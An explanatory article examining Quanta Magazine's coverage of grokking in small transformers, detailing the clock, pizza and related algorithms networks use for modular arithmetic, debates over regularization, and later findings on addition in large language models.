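# Quanta Magazine's coverage of grokking and mechanistic interpretability

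## Quanta's 2024 article and the discovery of grokking

Grokking is a phenomenon in machine learning in which a neural network memorizes the examples it trains on, fails on new examples for a long time afterwards, and then, as training continues, comes to answer the new ones correctly too. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described and named it in January 2022. The networks that first showed it are small enough to take apart, which made them useful specimens in mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to work out what procedure a trained network carries out from the numbers inside it. In April 2024 the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy explained both the phenomenon and the dissections to general readers in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*

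The Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and the basic sciences, launched the online magazine Quanta in 2012. According to Quanta Magazine's *About Quanta*, its reporters cover mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science and basic biology, and its staff choose their subjects without review by the foundation. The magazine fact-checks its articles and publishes them free, and partner publications reprint and translate them. It won the Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting in 2022. The grokking article came out on the founding editor's last day. In a farewell note, Quanta Magazine (2024) said its readership had grown twentyfold over the previous decade.

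Ananthaswamy begins with OpenAI's discovery, then covers the algorithms that later groups found inside such networks, and ends with why the networks end up generalizing instead of memorizing. Most of the people he quotes come from those later groups, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ziming Liu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Alethea Power, who led the OpenAI team, appears only through remarks from a 2022 talk. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, urges caution, calling modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with the tasks that networks now perform.

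### Networks, loss and overfitting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a program feeds it examples with known answers, called the training data, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round of adjustments is called a step. Researchers hold back other examples, called the test data, and use them only to check the network. A network that answers these correctly is said to generalize.

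A network with enough parameters can reduce its training loss almost to zero by memorizing each answer. Power compared this to a child who knows to respond "10" to "six plus four" but doesn't know how to add. When the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises, the network is overfitting, and engineers usually stop training at about that point. They also use regularization, a family of methods that favour simpler solutions. The main one here is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters.

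OpenAI's network was a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a row of symbols and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. Components called attention heads move information between positions in the row, layers of artificial neurons process it, and the network outputs a score for every symbol that could come next. The embeddings are also parameters, and they start out random, so they initially carry no information about what any symbol means.

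The tasks came mostly from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed point. On a clock, for example, 11 + 2 = 1. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 90 + 10 = 3. Dividing x by y in this system means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.

### The OpenAI experiment

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables, which they likened to solving a Sudoku. They tried about a dozen operations, most of them arithmetic modulo 97 and the rest on rearrangements of five objects. Each equation was five symbols (first operand, operation sign, second operand, equals sign, answer), and the network had to predict the last. Each number was a single arbitrary symbol rather than a string of digits, so nothing in the symbol for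 17 indicated that it comes after 16. The network could learn about the numbers only from the equations they appeared in.

The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, excluding embeddings. The first run in the paper used division modulo 97. The full table of equations has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because division by zero is undefined, and the team trained the network on a random half of them. With more than 80 parameters per training equation, the network had ample capacity to memorize them.

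Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. Power and colleagues had given this run ten times their usual number of steps and switched off weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. The lack of weight decay bears on the later question of whether grokking needs regularization. Their graph shows steps on a logarithmic axis, where the stretch from 100,000 to a million is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000, so the climb in test accuracy looks steep. On a linear axis, the climb would take up most of the graph's width.

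The length of the delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network was trained on. The team measured this most closely on the permutation group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two elements means carrying out one rearrangement after another. With 25 to 30% of the table as training data, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%, so five such cuts in a row would multiply the time by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Within a range of dataset sizes, the network still reached 100% test accuracy with less data but took longer, whereas less data usually makes the final result worse.

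Power and colleagues found that long delays before generalization were typical when the dataset was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize in the training time allowed. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together. Ananthaswamy's article omits this condition. It makes the delay seem to follow simply from training past the usual stopping point, so a reader could conclude that any overfitted network will generalize if trained for long enough.

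The 2022 paper offers little more than a preliminary correlation on the cause of grokking. The team trained many networks on the S5 task for the same number of steps, until about half had high test accuracy, and then measured how sharply the loss rose when the parameters changed slightly. Networks whose loss rose less sharply tended to generalize better (the rank correlation between sharpness and accuracy was −0.80).

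### The forgotten run

Ananthaswamy writes that someone on the team went on vacation without stopping a training run, and that the network suddenly became accurate on unseen data while they were away. This best-known part of the story is not in the paper. It comes from a talk that Power gave on September 14, 2022, at a dinner for women in technology that OpenAI hosted in San Francisco. Power recalled that a coworker came back after a week to find that the network had kept training and learned the task. The transcript is in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022).

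Ananthaswamy's version is tidier than Power's. He calls the dinner a conference. He ties the forgotten run to addition modulo 97, whereas Power left the task open ("addition or division or S5 composition or whichever task we had it working on"). He also writes that automatic testing alerted the rest of the team, which is not in the transcript and may come from his own reporting. Power told the story under the title "If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again" to encourage people who hoped to get into AI, which probably influenced how he told it.

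The story of the accidental discovery comes from Power, who led the team, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But the evidence for grokking does not depend on that accident. Power says the team recreated the effect many times, with two independent implementations, and the published curves come from planned runs with set budgets. Ananthaswamy's opening, in which OpenAI "reported" on networks "accidentally allowed to munch on data", conflates the accidental discovery with the published experiments.

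His choice of addition, where the paper's main graph shows division, makes only a small difference. The powers of 5, reduced modulo 97, pass through all 96 nonzero numbers before they repeat. If x is 5 to the power i and y is 5 to the power j, then x divided by y is 5 to the power i − j, with the exponents wrapping around at 96. Apart from zero, division modulo 97 is therefore subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers relabeled, and the relabeling has no effect on a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols. Power and colleagues make this argument in general form, and in their experiments subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data. Addition is somewhat easier, probably because the order of the operands makes no difference. The article gives no step counts, so readers don't learn that "much longer than usual" could mean a thousand times longer.

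Ananthaswamy writes that "the discovery held up" when the team checked other tasks and networks. It did for most of the tasks, including an artificial rule that called for division when the second number was odd and subtraction when it was even. But the paper also reports a failure that the article doesn't mention. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorized and never generalized, even with 95% of the table to train on. That experiment stopped at 100,000 steps, so a longer run might have ended differently.

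### The circle

Power and colleagues also examined how the trained networks represented their symbols. The output layer holds one row of numbers for each possible answer. The team plotted these rows in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighboring points close together. For modular addition, the points formed a ring. The team drew a line from each number to the number eight larger, which made the circular arrangement easier to see. Because the modulus, 97, is prime, a chain of such steps reaches every number once before returning to its start, so the order around the ring need not follow ordinary counting order.

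Quanta Magazine treats the ring as the high point of the discovery, "astonishing" because nobody had told the network what a modulus was. That is fair, since the arrangement can only have come from the equations. But it was less regular than the article suggests. The team saw clear structure in only some networks, and more of it in those trained with weight decay. A t-SNE plot is also a poor guide to exact shape, since it can distort larger distances while keeping neighbours together. Nor does the ring explain how the network adds the numbers, a problem that Nanda and others took up.

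### The word "grok"

Robert A. Heinlein invented "grok" for his 1961 science fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. The Martian verb literally means "to drink", and by extension to understand something so thoroughly that the observer merges with the observed. Programmers had used it for deep familiarity with a language or a tool long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Power intended the full Martian sense, and after reading out the definition told the audience that this was exactly what the networks do. Power said of the network with the ring that "it became the knowledge it was trying to get". Ananthaswamy similarly writes that his network "had grokked and become the solution".

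The team measured something narrower, the share of correct answers on the unseen entries of a table, plotted against the number of training steps. A network that scores 100% on this test has symbols only for the numbers 0 to 96, and it cannot add modulo 98 without further training. The ring gives the metaphor some support, because the structure of the problem appears in the network's parameters. But a network trained on a larger share of the same table may generalize with hardly any delay and reach the same perfect score, and nobody would say that it had grokked. The term refers to how late the improvement comes, while a lay reader will naturally take it as a claim about depth of understanding. Some researchers prefer "delayed generalization", a less vivid term that is closer to the data.

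Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, took the stronger reading in a short note on downes.ca, *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* He understood the article to mean that the network's internal structure becomes the phenomenon it is learning, so that its understanding of modular arithmetic is "physically arranged into a circle". The circle is a pattern in the network's stored numbers, visible when someone plots them, and not a physical arrangement of the computer's parts.

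Otherwise it is hard to separate the article's influence from that of the story it retold. Eight months earlier, Google researchers had published an explainer for non-specialists, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), which dates the discovery to 2021 and describes models that "suddenly flipped" from memorizing to generalizing. *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, a news piece in Communications of the ACM, repeats the story of the accidental run and a "lightbulb moment" but does not cite Quanta. The vacation story has also spread by video. In the forum thread *Who discovered grokking and why is the name hard to find?*, someone who had heard it from the YouTube channel Welch Labs checked the 2022 paper to learn who had left the network running, and found neither a name nor the word "vacation".

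## How a trained network adds numbers, and why its improvement looked sudden

Quanta's article centres on *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a network that has grokked modular addition computes the sums.

Their transformer had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, while OpenAI's had two layers. It took in two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers for their sum modulo 113. The team trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes over the data, adjusting the parameters once per pass. The network had memorized its training pairs by about pass 1,400, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Nanda said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that he stared at the weights for a week and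 a half before he saw what the network was doing.

### Addition by rotation

The network adds numbers by adding angles. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 11 is a turn of 330° and 2 is a turn of 60°. Together they make 390°, which ends at the same position as 30°, or 1, because a full turn returns to the start.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle. The calculation for 11 + 2 has three steps.

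1. **Look up the coordinates.** The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each input: 0.866 and −0.5 for 11, and 0.5 and 0.866 for 2.
2. **Combine them.** Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the summed angle. The cosine is cos a cos b − sin a sin b, here 0.866 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.866 = 0.866. The sine is sin a cos b + cos a sin b, here −0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30°.
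3. **Score every candidate answer.** Each candidate c gets the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

In general, the score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers are in counting order around the circle. At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart, about 45°, so the same numbers appear in a different order.

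The second step is the hard part for a network because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Two of the attention heads do some of this multiplication and the neurons complete it. The third step is easier. The score equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc), and since the candidates never change, cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be fixed numbers in the output weights. Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication. Quanta Magazine calls it the "clock" algorithm, a name that dates from a follow-up study at MIT.

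### Why one circle is not enough

With 113 numbers on one circle in counting order, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998. The probabilities depend on the gaps between scores, so the network would have to multiply every score by several thousand to make the right answer clearly more probable. That takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

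A different frequency separates adjacent answers but gives some other wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one. At frequency 14, the adjacent answer drops to 0.71, but the answer eight places away scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112/113 of a turn. At frequency 35, that same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two cosines removes the near-tie.

Quanta's article describes numbers arranged on a circle, but the network that the team studied most closely used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores for each possible answer. The circles' weights were somewhat unequal. If they were equal, the right answer would score 5 and an adjacent answer about −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.59, still well below the right one.

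Nothing in the task favours these five frequencies. Four other networks with different random starting values ended up with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyzed how frequencies are selected in a simpler two-layer network. They proved that the frequencies compete as they grow within each neuron early in training. The frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights becomes dominant.

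### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues support their interpretation with four lines of evidence, the first of which is periodicity. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a pattern contains. When the team applied one to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present in appreciable amounts. Later parts of the network used five of the six. The attention patterns and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed.

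Periodic numbers could serve some other calculation, so the team next examined the weights that connect the neurons to the answer scores. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98% of the variation in the neurons' combined output along each pattern. Five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

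The same structure appeared in individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the neuron's behaviour.

A formula can fit a network's activity without capturing what the network uses to compute its answers, so the team tested theirs with ablation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. This gain is tiny in absolute terms because the network already answered correctly, but it indicates that the part their description left out was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

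### What "discrete Fourier transforms" means here

Quanta Magazine writes that the network added numbers by performing "discrete Fourier transforms" on them, and the abstract of the 2023 paper has similar wording. A discrete Fourier transform takes a list of values, such as samples of a sound, and calculates how strongly each frequency is present. The network looks up each number in its embedding, a table with one row per number, and during training the rows come to hold sines and cosines. It doesn't search its input for rhythms, because a pair of numbers has none. Nanda explained on AXRP that the network has to learn only 113 values of the sine function, not the function in general.

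Calling the network's method a Fourier transform is technically defensible. The network receives the number 17 as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the place for 17 and 0 everywhere else. The Fourier transform of that list consists of the cosine and sine of 17w at every frequency w. The embedding supplies these values for a handful of frequencies, which makes it a partial transform. The researchers applied full transforms to the weights and activations to make the pattern visible. Quanta's description, "transforming the numbers using trigonometric functions", fits what the network does better than "Fourier transform" does.

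### Three phases of training

Once the team knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. For restricted loss, they deleted all other frequencies from the answer scores and computed the loss. It is low if the adding circuit works, even if the network has also memorized many answers. For excluded loss, they deleted the five frequencies and computed the loss on the training data. This should destroy answers that come from the adding circuit but not memorized ones, because memorization is spread thinly over all frequencies.

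| Phase | Passes | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat, high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the two ordinary curves hardly move for 8,000 passes, so someone watching only those would think training had stalled. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network's answers on its training pairs increasingly depend on the adding circuit. Test loss stays high because the memorized material still contributes to every score, adding only noise on unseen pairs. In cleanup, weight decay removes that material, leaving the circuit to determine the answers. Nanda's remark in Quanta that sudden things can "actually be gradual under the surface"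 fairly summarizes these curves.

Later experiments support the order of events. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) applies versions of both measures to 29 transformer runs that grokked, with checkpoints every 250 steps. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before grokking, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 steps before. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained a simpler network on addition modulo 31. In all 20 runs, the training loss varied by less than 8% over a 7,500-step window fixed in advance, while test accuracy climbed from zero to above 90%. Their training rule takes steps of a fixed length however flat the loss is, so the experiment shows that a network can learn while its training loss is nearly flat, but not how often this happens.

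Ananthaswamy writes in Quanta that grokking comes only when the network has "completely removed" the memorizing algorithm, but Nanda and colleagues place it during the removal. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit is still improving while the memorized material disappears. Nanda said on AXRP that the boundary between the last two phases is not perfectly clean.

The article is right that two solutions compete, but it calls the memorizing algorithm "simpler" and soon afterwards calls the generalizing one "less complex". Both can be true in different senses. Memorizing is easier to reach, because every adjustment that fixes one training answer helps immediately. But each additional pair takes more weight to memorize, while the adding circuit needs the same amount for any number of pairs. The circuit therefore needs smaller weights to reach the same low training loss.

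If this is correct, the amount of data should decide the outcome, and it largely does. Nanda's networks generalized at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but failed to generalize within 40,000 passes when trained on 10 or 20%. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes a critical dataset size below which training favors memorizing. Varma and colleagues (2023) used the same reasoning to predict that a network could lose its ability to generalize after grokking if training continued on too few examples. They confirmed this effect, called "ungrokking", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability.

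The hidden progress explains why a working circuit was available when test accuracy jumped, but not why the cleanup is so fast. Nanda told Filan that the paper had not rigorously answered this, and offered guesses. One was a feedback loop in which weight decay shrinks memorized material once its usefulness falls slightly below the penalty for keeping it, and the shrinking makes it even less useful. He also accepted Filan's objection that the measures don't give a threshold at which the jump will come. The team could define the measures only after working out how the finished network worked, which limits their value as a warning of sudden changes in a system that nobody yet understands.

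### Whether generalization needs regularization

According to Quanta Magazine, generalization wins "if the network is trained with an additional ingredient called regularization". This was true of Nanda's networks. Without weight decay, they memorized the training pairs and did not generalize, and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests the adding circuit never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay at two of the three strengths the team tried. But OpenAI's headline run, on division, generalized without weight decay.

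The data probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI trained that network on half of the table, while Nanda's was trained on 30%. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other methods they tried. Another possible reason, suggested by Nanda and colleagues, is that instabilities in the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights) can act as a hidden form of regularization in such runs.

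Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding can stop a network from learning before it generalizes. Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't change its answers. Eventually the right answer's score on a pair is so far above the others that the computer rounds the others away. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. The loss on that pair then becomes zero, and the signal for the correct answer vanishes.

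The team replaced the formula that turns scores into probabilities with one less prone to this error. Networks given 40% of the pairs modulo 113, which had previously stayed at chance, then grokked without any regularization, even as their weights grew substantially. When the team instead removed the part of each adjustment that only enlarges the scores, the networks generalized without the long delay. So weight decay may have been necessary in Nanda's experiments partly because it kept the scores from growing too large.

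Other results also weaken the link between generalization and shrinking weights. In Nanda's network the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, but He and colleagues saw this sum still growing while test loss dropped sharply, even with weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares. Nanda and colleagues had tried the same kind of penalty without success, though on a different network. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports a network that learned modular addition without weight decay. But that network trained on 80% of the pairs, and with so much data there may be little delay to explain.

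Weight decay alone can still cause grokking in some settings. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a model that multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit, and training first arrives near 0 and 2, which would make 3 + 4 equal 8. Weight decay then moves the weights towards the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 1 and 1, which gives ordinary addition. The model generalizes because the correct rule happens to have the smallest weights. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) gave the first complete proof that a model can fit its training data first and generalize later in this way, for a standard method of fitting linear models. It also showed that sufficiently weak weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long.

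In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) proved that a delay can also arise without weight decay. In their model, one faint feature determines the answer exactly, while hundreds of irrelevant features happen to match many of the training answers. The model learns the irrelevant features quickly and the faint one slowly, so good test results come late. Too much weight decay prevents the model from reaching the target accuracy.

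*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) shows how much grokking depends on the strength of weight decay, using ten runs at each setting on arithmetic modulo 97. At 0.01 and below, no run grokked. All ten did at 0.1, after about 12,700 steps on average, and all ten did at 1.0, after about 2,100. Only three grokked at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. The useful range depends on the task. For addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization at 1 but got grokking at 5, probably because such a small table is easy to memorize.

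## Whether other networks work the same way

Nanda and colleagues found the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles, in one network they examined closely and a few they checked more briefly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then trained many small transformers on modular addition and found that some use a different method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Pizza algorithm because it works with points inside a circle instead of on its edge.

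### Adding by averaging

Both algorithms place each number on a circle. In the Clock algorithm, the network must then multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. In the Pizza algorithm, it only has to average them. On a 12-hour face, 1 + 3 works like this:

1. The number 1 is at 30°, with coordinates (0.866, 0.5), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. Their midpoint is (0.433, 0.75), which lies in the direction of 60°.
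3. Doubling 60° gives 120°, the position of 4.

Quanta Magazine leaves out the doubling. It describes a line that bisects the angle between the two numbers and passes through the slice with the answer. On an ordinary clock face, that line passes through 2, not 4. The description works only if the circle is divided into 24 narrow slices, numbered from 1 to 12 twice.

Neurons can do the doubling with absolute values. The usual kind of neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so two of them together can produce an absolute value. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and the same formula turned by 45° gives roughly sin 2t. At 60° the results are −0.366 and 0.707, which together give an angle of about 117°. The nearest hour is 4, at 120°. In one network the team dissected, 44 neurons together did this for a single circle and followed the doubled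 angle closely.

### Opposite numbers

The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. On the clock face, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 should give 8, 10 and 12, but they all look the same after averaging.

A Pizza network gives each candidate answer c a score of about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)). The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.866 for inputs 1 and 3 but zero for 1 and 7. The second factor is the Clock score. Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether the right answer's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. In one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each of three circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

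That network added modulo 59. Because 59 is odd, no two points on a circle are exactly opposite each other. But the midpoint of the most nearly opposite pairs is less than 3% of the radius from the centre, so a little noise can change its direction. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

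The embedding had six circles, and with all six the network scored 100%. Three were the main circles, and each of the others was a partner to one of them, with every angle doubled. Doubling turns a gap of 180° into a full turn, so opposite numbers land on the same spot. On the clock face, 1 and 7 both move to 60°, and so does their midpoint. Reversing that direction gives 240°, the position of their sum, 8. These partner circles may matter little once training is over. Elsewhere, the paper reports 99.7% accuracy for the three main circles, not 91.4%, perhaps because that test left more of the embedding intact.

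Quanta Magazine calls the Pizza algorithm "theoretically just as accurate" as the Clock. That is fair for whole networks, since networks using either algorithm can reach 100% accuracy. For a single circle, it holds only with an odd modulus and perfect precision.

### What decides between the two

The MIT team varied how much each network could use its attention heads, from giving every position equal weight whatever the numbers were to working normally. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock and those with weak attention the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. This is probably because attention can multiply one input by another, as the Clock requires, whereas the remaining layers are better suited to sums and absolute values.

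Which method a network learned also depended on its width, the length of the lists of numbers that pass through it. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. At a width of 1,024, eight times the standard setting, the team got a Pizza network with normal attention after several tries. Some networks may use both methods, with Clock circles and Pizza circles side by side.

Many of the MIT networks may never have grokked in the original sense of generalizing after a delay, although Quanta Magazine describes the finding as one about "grokking neural networks". The MIT team trained on 80% of the possible pairs to save time, and Nanda's networks had generalized without delay when trained on 60%. The study compares the procedures that networks end up with, and is less informative about why generalization comes late.

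### The 40% figure

According to Quanta Magazine, about 40% of the algorithms that the MIT networks discovered were varieties of the Clock or the Pizza, and the team could not decipher the rest. The paper doesn't give this number, but reports that 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had circular embeddings. The share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. No average of these figures comes to 40%, so Quanta's number could come from an interview or a different count.

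The researchers drew the attention strength at random for each run, and a different range would have given a different mix, so these percentages are not natural rates at which networks find the Clock or the Pizza. Their test for circularity was also strict, requiring the main patterns in the embedding to match pure waves at 99.5% or better. Embeddings that failed included some arranged along a line and others along looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later analysis. Quanta Magazine is right that many networks remained unexplained, but its figure implies a larger explained share than the published figures do, especially for deeper networks.

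### One procedure behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem splits one modular sum into smaller ones. To find 7 + 10 modulo 12, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 4 instead, because 3 × 4 = 12 and the two have no common factor. Modulo 3 the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as possible answers. Modulo 4 it is 3 + 2 = 1, which leaves 1, 5 and 9. Only 5 is on both lists, so 7 + 10 is 5 modulo 12.

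A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split this way, but a network can still use a circle to narrow down the answer. In Nanda's network, numbers eight places apart fall at almost the same point on the circle with frequency 14, so a neuron tuned to that frequency responds almost equally to 10, 18 and 26. These numbers form an approximate version of one of the lists above, and the network uses the other circles to distinguish them.

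The team proved that if a network's frequencies are random, the number of frequencies it needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Going from a modulus of 100 to one of 10,000 roughly doubles that number. The number of frequencies in trained networks followed the same curve. The researchers trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They could usually replace the neurons in the first layer with pure waves without lowering accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed more complicated formulas.

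This account explains why networks with different internal arithmetic have such similar neurons. It may also cover some of the networks that the MIT team could not read, because it starts from the neurons and doesn't need a neat circle in the embedding. The Clock and the Pizza still differ, since the Clock multiplies while the Pizza averages, and only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared account to a general method for searching a network of points, and the Clock and the Pizza to different programs that carry it out.

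### Multiplication in another order

Modular multiplication looked like an exception because earlier studies had reported that networks trained on it use all frequencies about equally, rather than only a few, as in addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) traced this result to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

The relabeling that turns division modulo 97 into subtraction works here too. Labeling each nonzero number by its exponent as a power of 3 turns the multiplication table modulo 113 into an addition table modulo 112. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which equals 17 modulo 113.

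Nguyen trained a copy of Nanda's network on 30% of the multiplication table. It memorized its training pairs by about pass 500 and generalized between passes 9,000 and 14,000. When the numbers were in ordinary order, no frequency stood out in the embedding, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned mainly to one frequency. When they were in exponent order, four frequencies stood out, and 496 neurons (96.9%) had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency. Follow-up runs gave similar results for ten primes, and for about 80% of random starting values with the prime 113.

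An apparent lack of structure may only mean that researchers have used the wrong coordinates. But the evidence is weaker than Nanda's. Nguyen describes patterns in the weights and activations but reports no ablations to show that the network depends on them. The missing 20% of runs could also have reached other solutions.

### Wrong answers in the training data

Quanta Magazine also reports an experiment at the University of Maryland in which a network learned the right answers to questions whose training answers were wrong. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. They used half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and replaced 35% of the answers with random numbers, so about 1,650 training examples were wrong.

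With strong weight decay, the network reached 100% accuracy on the test data but only about 65% on the training data. It was giving the correct sums for the corrupted examples, which counted as mistakes because the labels were wrong. It had first learned the false answers along with the true ones, then lost the false ones as training continued.

The article omits the run without regularization, in which the network also generalized almost perfectly but kept the false answers. Training and test accuracy were therefore both close to 100%. Moderate weight decay removed only some of the errors, and very strong weight decay eventually destroyed the network's ability to add. In this setting, correcting the training data therefore required enough pressure against memorization as well as grokking.

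The researchers could separate the two abilities. Neurons with regular, wave-like weights did the adding, and those with irregular weights stored the errors. When the researchers removed the irregular neurons one by one, the network stopped giving the false answers but kept its test accuracy. When they started with the most regular neurons, it lost the ability to add but still gave the false answers. The results add to the evidence against Quanta Magazine's phrase "completely removed", because memorized errors can remain in a network that answers every new question correctly.

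### Addition in large language models

In April 2024, Quanta Magazine warned that researchers had studied only "extremely small networks" and that the findings might not hold for larger ones. Two groups have since examined how language models with billions of parameters do arithmetic. They studied some of the same models but reached different conclusions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, asked three models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

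The researchers found that the models represent each number on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that tracks its size. The circle with period 10, for instance, gives the last digit. They call the whole arrangement a helix because a circle combined with a line makes a spiral. The line is useful because ordinary addition has to distinguish 50 from 150, which all four circles put in the same place.

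To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced its internal representation of the first number with a helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer that matched the new number by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own full representation of that number. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

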